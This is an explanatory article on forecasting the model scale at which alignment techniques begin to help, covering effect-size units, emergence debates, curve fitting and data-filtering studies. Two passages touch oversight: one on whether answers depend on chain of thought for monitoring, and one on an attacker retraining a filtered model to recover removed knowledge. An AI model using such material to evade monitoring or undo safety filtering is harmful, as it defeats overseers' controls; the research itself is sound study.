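# Forecasting the Model Scale at Which an Alignment Technique Starts to Help

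## Why a technique can fail on small models and work on large ones

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, such as by answering honestly, following instructions and refusing to help with harmful acts. For language models, which power chatbots, these techniques range from placing a few thousand words of sample dialogue before the user's question to long rounds of further training on human judgements. Researchers usually try a new technique on small models first. Some techniques have no effect or do harm on small models but help on larger ones. The model size at which a technique starts to help is called the crossover scale. Forecasting it means using results from models a researcher can afford to test to estimate how large a model has to be before the technique is worth using.

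### Scale, model family, baseline and effect size

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network; an "8B" model has eight billion of them. Training sets their values by running enormous amounts of text through the network and correcting its predictions. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For most model families, plotting results against parameters or against compute gives curves of nearly the same shape, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) observe in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, because developers have raised compute roughly in proportion to parameters. Sometimes the choice matters a good deal. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher but took about as much compute to train, so the two models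 are close together on a compute axis and far apart on a parameter axis. Scale can also be measured by a capability score, which is a model's result on a fixed set of tests. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) allows any of the three measures. Each comparison has to use the same measure throughout.

Size should also be the main thing that differs between the models. Comparing one developer's 1B model with another's 70B model mixes the effect of size with the effects of data, architecture and training procedure. A model family reduces this problem because it is a set of models of several sizes that one developer trains in much the same way and releases together. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used seven models built at the AI company Anthropic, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size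 of the one before. The sizes increase by a ratio because the effects of scale tend to spread over orders of magnitude, which is also why nearly every chart in this field has a logarithmic horizontal axis.

The baseline is the same model without the technique, or with the older method that the technique should replace. The effect size is how much better or worse the model does with the technique than with the baseline, on a stated measure. If $S_T(N)$ is the score with the technique at scale $N$, and $S_B(N)$ the baseline score, then

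$$\Delta(N) = S_T(N) - S_B(N),$$

with the sign flipped where a low score is the good one, as with a rate of harmful answers. Suppose a technique takes a 1B model from 40% to 36% on some test, and a 30B model of the same family from 62% to 70%. The effect size is minus 4 points on the small model and plus 8 on the large one, and the crossover scale $N^*$, where $\Delta(N^*) = 0$, lies somewhere between. The baseline, meanwhile, rose by 22 points with no help from the technique. So a chart that shows only the treated models getting better with size leaves the question open: the untreated ones may be getting better just as fast.

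### Human feedback and the alignment tax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the technique that comes up most often in this literature. People chat with a model that offers two replies at each turn, and they pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the preference model, on those choices. It gives every reply a number, and training adjusts it until the replies that people preferred get the higher numbers. The gap between two scores converts into a probability that a person would choose reply A over reply B,

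$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}},$$

so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. Next, the original model writes replies to a large stock of prompts, the preference model scores each reply, and reinforcement learning shifts the original model's parameters towards whatever scores well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whose procedure this is, also subtract a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

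Alignment training can weaken some of a model's other skills. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, calls such a loss an alignment tax and says developers may not adopt a technique whose tax is high. An alignment bonus is the reverse, a gain in capability. A technique's effect therefore has at least two curves across model scale, one for the behaviour it should improve and one for the skills it may damage, and these may cross zero at different scales. Training with human feedback reduced capability in small models and increased it in large ones.

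An alignment tax is hard to interpret without knowing how much alignment the technique achieved. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that the tax grew with the reward from the preference model, so a lightly applied technique will appear to have a small tax on a model of any size. Canale proposes bringing every model to the same safety target before measuring how much capability it lost.

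### The trouble with testing on small models

Researchers test on small models to save money. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the company Martian, puts the cost of producing and publishing an 8B model at $92,759. That is about 0.1% of the training budget of a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its day. A proper test also needs several versions of the technique and repeated runs of each, which multiplies the cost.

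Testing only on small models can lead to two mistakes. A researcher may drop a technique that needs scale after it fails at 1B parameters, and nobody discovers the mistake because nobody tries the technique again at 100B. Something similar happened with a capability. When GPT-3, at 175B parameters, failed to beat chance on a test of word meanings, its developers suspected the architecture, but Wei and colleagues report that a 540B model of the same general design later beat chance. The opposite mistake is to adopt a technique as standard because it worked on every model the laboratory was able to test, and then miss that it has stopped working on a larger model because nobody compared that model with and without it.

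Upadhyay and colleagues want governments to make large laboratories release small copies of their biggest models. Their case rests on the claim that safety methods carry over reliably from small models to large ones, partly because capabilities grow smoothly with scale. But a technique's effect can change smoothly with scale and still change sign. Their experimental evidence is better, but the experiments they cite with steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour) move between models at most eight times apart in size. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide newer support, finding that training methods developed by automated researchers for one model still reduced alignment failures on models up to 4.7 times larger. The copies that Upadhyay and colleagues propose would have between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters, so the originals would be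 20 to 200 times larger. Over a gap that large, it seems safer to heed the warning from Bai and colleagues that work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models".

### Why the effect depends on scale

Many techniques rely on abilities that a small model may not have. The sample dialogue that Askell and colleagues put in front of questions runs to 4,600 words and fourteen conversations. A model has to read it, work out what sort of assistant it depicts, and act like that assistant while solving the problem. On a coding test, the smaller models did worse with the dialogue than without it. Techniques that have a model reason in steps or judge its own answers make similar demands. Some cases may have a hard lower limit. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with $l$ sequential steps might need a network whose number of layers grows at least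 in proportion to $l$. If a missing ability is the reason a technique fails, the crossover should depend on that ability and not on the parameter count, so a small model with better training data could cross earlier than an older, larger one. A researcher can check this by testing the ability on its own. For example, a model that picks the better of two answers no more often than chance has no useful judgment to contribute to a technique based on self-criticism.

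A second possibility is that the technique works at every size and the measure fails to register it. The floor is the range of scales where a model scores so low that no difference between methods can show. Take a problem with ten steps that earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, scores $p^{10}$. Now let a technique add five points to $p$ at every scale:

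| Model | $p$ without and with the technique | Score without | Score with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.3% | about 0.2 points |
| Large | 0.90 → 0.95 | 34.9% | 59.9% | 25 points |

A test of a few hundred problems would not detect the first effect, so a chart would show the technique "switching on" with size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same dispute about capabilities, where sudden jumps in accuracy become smooth curves once researchers score the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Wei and colleagues accept that all-or-nothing scoring hides early progress but consider it an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no steps to give partial credit for. Either way, if small models score near the minimum on a test, the crossover is hard to use in a forecast, because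 it marks the scale at which that test becomes easy enough to be informative and will move when the test changes. Scores near the minimum can hide an effect but cannot make a technique look harmful, so a clearly negative effect on small models needs another explanation.

The remaining reason is that training itself may disturb a small model more than a large one. *Mix Data or Merge Models* (2025) describes the alignment tax as forgetting, because the parameters that hold a model's earlier skills must change to hold the new behaviour. A larger network has more room for both. The evidence for this popular explanation is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, wiped out up to 80% of what smaller models had gained in their original training, while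 larger models kept more. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds only a marginal benefit from size, and *RL's Razor* (2025) finds the same trade-off between learning and forgetting from 3B to 14B. *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting except on a few abilities such as citing sources. On balance, size probably protects against some kinds of damage from some kinds of training, but the evidence doesn't support a forecast that assumes more than that.

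The disturbance can also come from the recipe, meaning the data, settings and procedure used to apply a technique. Almost all the human feedback that Bai and colleagues used came from conversations with 52B models. They note that this may have put their small models at a disadvantage, because text from a small model is unlike the text the preference model was trained on. In that case, the apparent effect of size is partly due to this mismatch, and collecting feedback on text from small models might reduce it.

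Each of these causes affects the curve differently. Forgetting alone makes the effect negative on small models and closer to zero on larger ones, but never positive, because a model doesn't improve just by forgetting less. A bonus requires something more, such as an ability that the technique can draw on. Floor effects keep the curve flat at zero up to some model size, which depends on the test. In practice the causes overlap, and one curve from one test is rarely enough to tell them apart.

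### Shapes of the curve

Plotted against scale, the effect size can take any of five broad shapes.

| Shape | Effect on small models | Effect on large models | Crossings of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to help | Zero or negative | Positive | One, upward |
| Stops helping | Positive | Zero or negative | One, downward |
| Always helps | Positive | Positive | None |
| Never helps | Zero or negative | Zero or negative | None |
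| Helps only in a middle range | Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Two, up and then down |

The model size at which a technique starts to help varies widely. The thresholds in the list Wei and colleagues compiled range from 40 million parameters, for a method of writing out intermediate sums, to 280 billion, for adding explanations to a prompt's examples.

Techniques that stop helping as models grow often repair a weakness that larger models have less of. Outside alignment, *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) shows that small models acting as agents become more likely to repeat a failed command once it appears in their transcript, and that the problem is milder in the larger model within a family. A fix for this problem would therefore help larger models less.

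A claim that a technique "always" or "never" helps covers only the model sizes tested. The safety reminder in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety* (2026), which inserts cautionary phrases into a model's reasoning, helped at 7B, 8B and 32B, but the largest of these is less than five times the size of the smallest. Askell and colleagues found convincing evidence for a "never" when they compared plain imitation of good examples with training a model to tell good from bad. The second method had little advantage at any size up to 52B when the data had only two labels, such as pass and fail.

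Researchers are most likely to miss the benefit of a technique that helps only mid-sized models. This pattern can arise when a technique requires skill that small models lack and teaches something that the largest models do unprompted. Anyone who tests only the smallest and largest models in a family will conclude that such a technique never helps. Even without such a technique, performance doesn't always improve with scale. *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, in Communications of the ACM, describes tasks on which scores fall as models grow, and Canale cites U-shaped trends as a reason to distrust extrapolation from small models.

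How a technique's effect changes with model size depends on the measure as well as the technique. On coding problems, the sample dialogue from Askell and colleagues hurt small models and helped the 13B and 52B ones. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size.

On small models alone, a technique that starts to help at larger scale looks the same as one that never helps or one that helps only in a middle range. Forecasters try to tell these cases apart before paying for the large model. They apply one recipe to several sizes of one model family, measure the effect size at each, fit a curve to those values against the logarithm of scale, and solve for the scale where the curve crosses zero. That estimate needs an interval, since noise in a handful of measurements can move it a long way. Forecasters also need to state whether the estimate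 falls between measured sizes or beyond the largest one and, where money allows, test it on a larger model left out of the fit.

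## Choosing how to measure the help and how to measure the scale

A forecast of the crossover scale needs one unit for how much the technique helps and another for how large the model is. Two forecasters with the same results can reach different crossover scales because they chose different units. Some techniques that help about equally at every size seem to switch on at a certain size because of the units chosen.

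### Percentage points and log-odds

The simplest measure of an effect is the difference in percentage points. Users often care about this difference, since a gain of eight points on an honesty test means eight more honest answers per hundred. But the gain in points depends heavily on the model's starting score.

Log-odds correct for much of this. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a model that scores 50% has odds of 1 and a model that scores 90% has odds of 9. The effect in log-odds is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two odds:

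$$\Delta_{\text{log-odds}} = \ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B},$$

where $p_T$ is the score with the technique and $p_B$ the baseline score. A technique that doubles the odds adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, to any model:

| Score without the technique | Score with doubled odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0.7 |
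| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Suppose the five rows are five sizes of one model family, smallest first. The technique has the same effect on every model, but the gain in percentage points is almost zero at first, then rises, then shrinks. A researcher who counts a technique as helpful once it adds five points would conclude that it starts to help when the baseline reaches about 6% and stops helping at about 89%.

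Noise makes the late start look more convincing. On a test of 500 questions, the smallest model goes from about five right answers to about ten, which could easily be luck, while the middle one goes from 250 to 333, a gain too large to be luck. If the two runs are independent samples, a researcher needs roughly 2,400 questions to have a good chance of detecting the smallest model's gain. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove this problem, because the smallest model's estimate still rests on about five right answers before and ten after, which gives a standard error of about 0.55 on an effect of 0.7.

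Percentage points and log-odds always agree on the sign of an effect, because log-odds rise whenever the score rises. The true break-even size is therefore the same in both, but the size estimated from a fitted line can differ. Suppose a technique moves a 1B model from 10% to 8% and a 10B model from 50% to 60%. In points, the effects are −2 and +10, and a straight line against the logarithm of size crosses zero at about 1.5B. In log-odds, the effects are −0.25 and +0.41, and the line crosses zero at about 2.4B. These two measurements are not enough to choose between the lines, but testing a third model of around 2B would help.

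Log-odds also cause problems at some scores. A score of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so a researcher has to lengthen the test or add a small correction. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses every answer still scores about 25%. If a technique doubles the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, from 1% to 2%, and the model guesses the rest, its score rises from 25.8% to 26.5%. The log-odds of the raw score rise by only 0.04, which hides the improvement because the score is still close to the 25% floor. Correcting the score for guessing before computing the log-odds avoids this.

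### Sudden changes and the choice of score

Researchers have argued over a closely related problem since 2022. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results cannot predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

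Their argument starts from a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model predicts at each step. They assume that the model's average error on a token (its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token) falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters $N$. The probability of getting one token right is then

$$p(N) = \exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

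where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. An answer of $L$ tokens that earns credit only when every token is right then behaves like the ten-step problem in the previous section: accuracy is roughly $p(N)^L$, which stays near zero for a long stretch of sizes and then climbs steeply. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives roughly $L(1-p(N))$, which falls gradually. Counted that way, the technique in the ten-step problem removes half a mistake from the small model and half a mistake from the large one.

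Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, asking the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with scale. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement became smooth. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, not that emergence never happens.

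Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, was not persuaded that this matters much. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he points out that a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so a score that gives 37 partial credit measures something the user doesn't want. He agrees that a smooth score would be valuable if it predicted the all-or-nothing one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For real tasks with many steps, nobody may know in advance how high the hurdle is or which smaller skills make up the jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that researchers may find the smooth score only after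 the natural one has surprised them.

There is also evidence that some jumps remain when the score is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 datasets. On four of these, two of exam questions and two of math word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For the exam questions, the researchers also used two continuous scores, and the threshold remained with both. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options.

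The Brier score did improve a little before the threshold, but that can happen without any gain in knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, though it knows no more about the answer. An alignment technique that only made a model less confident could therefore look helpful on this score without increasing the number of right answers, which is a reason to report both.

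In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point fell into two clusters, one that had learned a task and one that had not, and the clusters remained under a continuous score. If a technique's effect behaves like this near its crossover, a single training run at each size could put the crossover almost anywhere in the region. A smooth score can also be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that forecasting results on multiple-choice tests requires predicting the probability of the wrong options as well as the right one, and the wrong ones fluctuate as models grow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them, which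 seems a fair reading of the evidence.

The argument about scoring applies only in part to crossovers. Both formulas above improve whenever $p$ improves, so, like the floor, they can hide a gain but cannot turn it into a loss. Wei gives the best-known example of an effect that does change sign, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Small models do worse with it, and large models do much better.

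### Converting the effect into training compute

A third unit for the effect is the amount of training compute that would produce the same change. Train a model with the technique, using compute $C$, and record its score. Then find the compute $C_B$ at which the baseline reaches that same score. The compute-equivalent effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{compute}} = \log_{10}\frac{C_B}{C}.$$

A value of +1 means the technique helps as much as training with ten times the compute, and −1 means it leaves the model at the level of a baseline trained with a tenth of the compute. Zero is still the crossover, provided the baseline improves steadily with compute. This unit is useful because compute means the same thing on every test. However, researchers have to train or obtain baselines at many sizes, because they can't tell from one baseline how much compute a given score takes. Burden, the resources needed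 to bring a model to a fixed safety target, is a separate quantity.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured a safety technique in this way. They wanted to stop a model from acquiring a dangerous skill by removing the relevant text before training. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous skills worth removing, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep neighbouring knowledge, such as biology, intact. The technique succeeds if the model gets worse at medicine, so the desired compute-equivalent effect on medical text is negative. Rathi and Radford invert the ratio and call $C/C_B$ the compute slowdown.

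Rathi and Radford started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained a small classifier to find the medical parts. Document filtering discards every page that the classifier marks as medical. Token filtering acts on individual tokens within a page, in one of two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it also replaces them in the input with a blank marker. They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each version of the data and on the unfiltered original, and measured each model's loss on medical papers, biology papers and unrelated academic papers.

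At 1.8B, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7000 times on medical text, against about 30 times for document filtering. In other words, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown grew with scale for both kinds of filtering. The reason is that filtering made the medical loss fall more slowly as compute rose. If the baseline's loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered model's as $C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$, then

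$$\frac{C}{C_B} \propto C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, for instance, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

The figure of 7000 needs some care because loss falls slowly with compute, so a modest gap in loss converts into an enormous gap in compute. If loss fell as the 0.1 power of compute, a loss 10% higher would correspond to 2.6 times less compute, and 7000 times less compute would make the loss only 2.4 times as high. The figure also depends on a very small baseline model. Rathi and Radford increased the training text along with model size, so compute grew roughly as the square of the parameters. One seven-thousandth of the 1.8B model's compute would therefore train a model of about 22 million parameters, but their main series starts at 61 million. The exact number depends on how the baseline behaves near or below the bottom of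 that range, while the 30-fold figure for document filtering falls well within it. Even with a large error, token filtering comes out far ahead of document filtering.

Other tests at 1.8B support the result. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance, with no noticeable drop outside medicine except a slight one in biology for token filtering. Rathi and Radford could run these tests only on the largest models because the smaller baselines were too weak at the questions to show whether filtering did anything, which is an instance of the floor. With exam scores alone, they would have had one usable size and no trend, whereas loss gave a signal at every size. Loss has its own bias here because loss masking acts directly on it, which is partly why they ran the exam questions.

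Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked at every scale they measured, from 61M to 1.8B parameters, and that its effect grew with scale. That range therefore contains no crossover to forecast, but a forecaster could still ask at what scale the slowdown will pass some useful level, such as 1000 times. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that the effect reverses at much larger scales, where a capable model might learn a forbidden subject from the few examples that slip through the filter or from documents it finds with a search tool.

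The same work also simulated an attacker who has a copy of the filtered model and trains it further on medical text until it matches the unfiltered baseline. Larger models needed less of this retraining than smaller ones, as a share of the original training compute, so on this measure filtering gets weaker with scale even though the slowdown gets stronger. Filtering still improved with scale relative to RMU, an established method that tries to erase knowledge after training, because RMU weakened faster. At 1.8B, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU. How filtering changes with scale therefore depends on the measure and the baseline, so both need to be specified.

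### Parameters, training compute or capability

Choosing a measure of scale for the horizontal axis raises a similar problem. Parameter counts are easy to find, at least for openly released models, but they leave out how much text a model was trained on and how good that text was. Du and colleagues point to LLaMA-13B, which beat the 175B GPT-3 on a broad set of exam questions despite using less training compute. Training compute reflects both the size of the network and the amount of training, but not the quality of the data, and developers of the largest models often don't publish their compute figures.

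Du and colleagues propose the model's loss on its training text as a better axis. They trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters, tested them repeatedly during training, and found that models with the same loss scored about the same on their 12 datasets, whatever their size. But loss depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 in their models does not apply to another developer's models. Loss suits a laboratory that keeps its data fixed and varies only size and training time.

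A capability score, whether from one test or many benchmarks combined, can be compared across model families because it measures what a model can do. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) compared capability with size as measures of scale for a property that matters to safety, which is how much a model's answer depends on its written chain of thought. Some developers hope to monitor models by reading that text, which works only if the answer depends on it. Xin tested 25 open models of up to 14B parameters from four families. Each model had to track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's working with a wrong but valid one, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer followed from the altered step.

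| Model | Working correct up to the altered step | Answer follows the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 20% | 13% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, before post-training | 53% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 73% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, after post-training | 93% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 85% |

Across all 25 models, reliance on the written steps had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of those steps. Size was a weaker predictor of reliance. Over the 16 models in the three families with a range of sizes, the rank correlation between size and reliance was 0.90 (against 0.98 for accuracy over all 25), and a smooth curve fitted to size explained 74% of the variation in reliance. The size at which a model's answers start to follow its written steps more than half the time also differs by family. The Llama models pass that threshold between 3B and 8B parameters, the Gemma models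 between 1B and 4B, and the post-trained Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 1.7B, while OLMo 2 has not reached it at 7B. Step accuracy gives a more consistent threshold across families, since every model in the study that scored 54% or lower is below the halfway point and every model that scored 85% or higher is above it.

Some of this close fit is built into the task. A model that can't keep track of the boxes can't carry an altered arrangement forward correctly either, so low accuracy nearly guarantees low measured reliance. Xin checked this by keeping only the problems where the model's own working had been correct. Among the 12 more capable models, reliance still rose with size, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so size helps predict reliance beyond what step accuracy predicts. The study covers one artificial task and measures a property of models, not the effect of a technique against a baseline.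 It supports using capability as the axis but doesn't show that crossover scales line up as neatly.

The wording of the task also affected how well small models did. In early trials with five unlabelled boxes, all the small models failed almost completely, partly because they couldn't follow the format. Labelling the positions and having the models restate each swap was enough to get usable results from some of them.

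A capability score should come from different questions than the ones used to measure the technique's effect. Otherwise the baseline score appears on both axes, and a baseline that scores high by luck moves its point to the right, because the model looks more capable, and down, because the technique seems to add less. With noisy tests, that alone can make a technique's benefit appear to shrink as models improve.

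Another disadvantage of using capability as the axis is that a developer doesn't know how well a new model will score before training it, but does know how many parameters it will have and roughly how much compute it will use. Xin suggests predicting in two stages, from scale to capability and then from capability to reliance. A forecaster who places a crossover at a certain capability score also has to predict in two stages, and any error in predicting the new model's score carries over into the forecast of whether the technique will help it.

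## Fitting one curve with the technique and one without it

After choosing the units, a forecaster starts with two scores at each of several model sizes, one with the technique and one without it. The forecaster can turn these scores into a curve for the technique's effect in two ways. The two-curve method fits one curve to the scores with the technique and another to the baseline scores, then subtracts the baseline curve from the first. The paired-difference method subtracts the baseline score at each model size, then fits a single curve to the differences.

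If a forecaster fits one straight line to the scores with the technique and another to the scores without it, using ordinary least squares with the same model sizes and equal weights, the gap between the lines is exactly the line that best fits the paired differences. The two methods give different results when the curves bend, when some models have only one of the two scores, and when the forecaster estimates how uncertain the effect is.

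### When to pair the scores and when to fit two curves

Pairing helps most when the two scores share noise. A 7B model may turn out a little better than its size suggests, because of a lucky training run, and that luck raises its score both with the technique and without it. An easy set of test questions does the same. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the two have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

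$$\sigma_\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 points and $\rho$ is 0.8, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 if their errors were uncorrelated. A forecaster who fits two curves and treats their errors as independent will therefore report an uncertainty more than twice as large as the real one. Resampling whole models avoids this overestimate because it keeps each model's two scores together. Pairing reduces the uncertainty much less for a technique that changes the original training, such as a data filter, because the two scores then come from separate training runs and share only the test questions.

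Fitting separate curves to the scores with and without the technique works better than fitting one curve to the differences between them when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a technique doubles the odds of success at every model size, its gain in percentage points rises with scale and then shrinks. A straight line fitted to the differences during the rise will predict a gain that keeps growing. Two curves that each level off near 100% avoid this error, as does taking the differences in log-odds, although log-odds are noisy for weak models. The baseline curve can also use every published score from a model without the technique, including models that nobody has tried it on.

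Fitting two separate curves requires estimating more parameters than fitting a line to the paired differences. Suppose a model family has four sizes. A curve with a free lower limit, upper limit, slope and position has four parameters, so it can pass through all four points exactly, leaving no data to check the fit. A straight line through the four paired differences has two parameters, which leaves some check. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) puts the usual number of sizes in an open model family at three to five. It also reports that extrapolating within a single family typically took at least five models. Even then, the Qwen1.5 and OPT families each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

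### Lines, sigmoids and power laws

The simplest curve for paired differences is a straight line in the logarithm of scale, $\Delta(N) = a + b\log_{10}N$, which crosses zero at $N^* = 10^{-a/b}$. It is reasonable over a short range of sizes where scores stay well away from 0% and 100%.

For accuracy over a wider range, the usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$S(x) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}},$$

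where $x$ is the logarithm of scale, $y_0$ is the lowest score (the guessing rate on a multiple-choice test) and $y_0+L$ is the highest. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared it with three alternatives on a public leaderboard of open models. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, as a function of training compute, using the models from one period. Then they checked whether 98% of the next period's models fell below the curve. The sigmoid missed that target by 2.2 percentage points on average, a more flexible curve by 2.4, a step function by 2.8, and a flat line that ignored compute by 3.6. The flexible curve had fitted the original models slightly better, so the extra freedom bought nothing on new ones.

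Zhang and colleagues ran this check only within the range of compute that the older models covered, so it supports the sigmoid's shape but not its use for extrapolation. On a test of hard mathematics, newer models kept beating the curve fitted to older ones. A baseline curve fitted to old models is therefore too low for new ones, which makes a technique tried on new models look better than it is.

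Whether two sigmoids cross depends on their limits as well as their slopes. If both run from 0% to 100%, each one is a straight line in log-odds, and two lines cross exactly once unless they are parallel, at

$$x^* = \frac{a_B - a_T}{b_T - b_B},$$

where the subscripts mark the baseline and the technique. Parallel lines never cross, and such a technique helps at every size or harms at every size. A crossing may also lie so far below the smallest usable model, or above the largest anyone could build, that it might as well not exist.

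With different upper limits the curves can cross twice. Suppose a technique makes a model's score climb faster with size but caps it at 80%, perhaps because it makes the model refuse a fifth of the questions. The baseline has no such cap. With $x$ as the logarithm of size relative to 10B, let the baseline be $1/(1+e^{1-1.5x})$ and the score with the technique $0.8/(1+e^{-4x})$:

| Size | Without the technique | With it | Effect in points |
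|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8% | 1% | −6 |
| 10B | 27% | 40% | +13 |
| 100B | 62% | 79% | +16 |
| 1,000B | 88% | 80% | −8 |

The technique starts to help at about 5B and stops a little under 400B. A forecaster who had results only up to 100B and assumed that both curves end at 100% would find the lower crossing but miss the upper one.

Loss, which falls as models improve, needs a different curve. The standard one is a power law that levels off at a limit:

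$$\text{loss}(C) = E + A\,C^{-\gamma}.$$

Researchers often call $E$ a floor, but it is a limit on the loss and is unrelated to the floor in test scores. The term with $A$ dominates at small compute and $E$ dominates at large compute, so a technique can begin behind and finish ahead. If the exponent $\gamma$ is the same in both cases, the crossover is where

$$C^{\gamma} = \frac{A_T - A_B}{E_B - E_T}.$$

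Nobody can measure $E$ directly, because it is the value for an infinitely large training run, and the formula is very sensitive to it. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the estimate of $E_B - E_T$ is half the true value, the predicted crossover compute is 32 times too large.

### Chain of thought and voting across 77 models

Ruan and colleagues carried out the fullest test of the two-curve method. Each model family has few models, so Ruan's team pooled 77 openly available models from 21 families. Because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skill, the researchers built their scale from benchmark scores.

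They collected each model's results on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first accounted for close to 80% and was roughly an average of all the tests. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. Within a single model family, the first combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so it can stand in for scale.

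The forecast itself is a sigmoid in these three components. For the tests of chain of thought, the fit comes down to a straight line in log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha,$$

where $Y$ is the accuracy and $S_1$ to $S_3$ are the components. A position on this scale means little to a reader, so Ruan and colleagues converted it into compute. Call the right-hand side $P$. Among the Llama 2 models, which Meta released in three sizes, $P$ follows a line $w\log_{10}C + b$. Solving that line for $C$ gives the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match any other model, and they used this Llama-equivalent compute as the horizontal axis.

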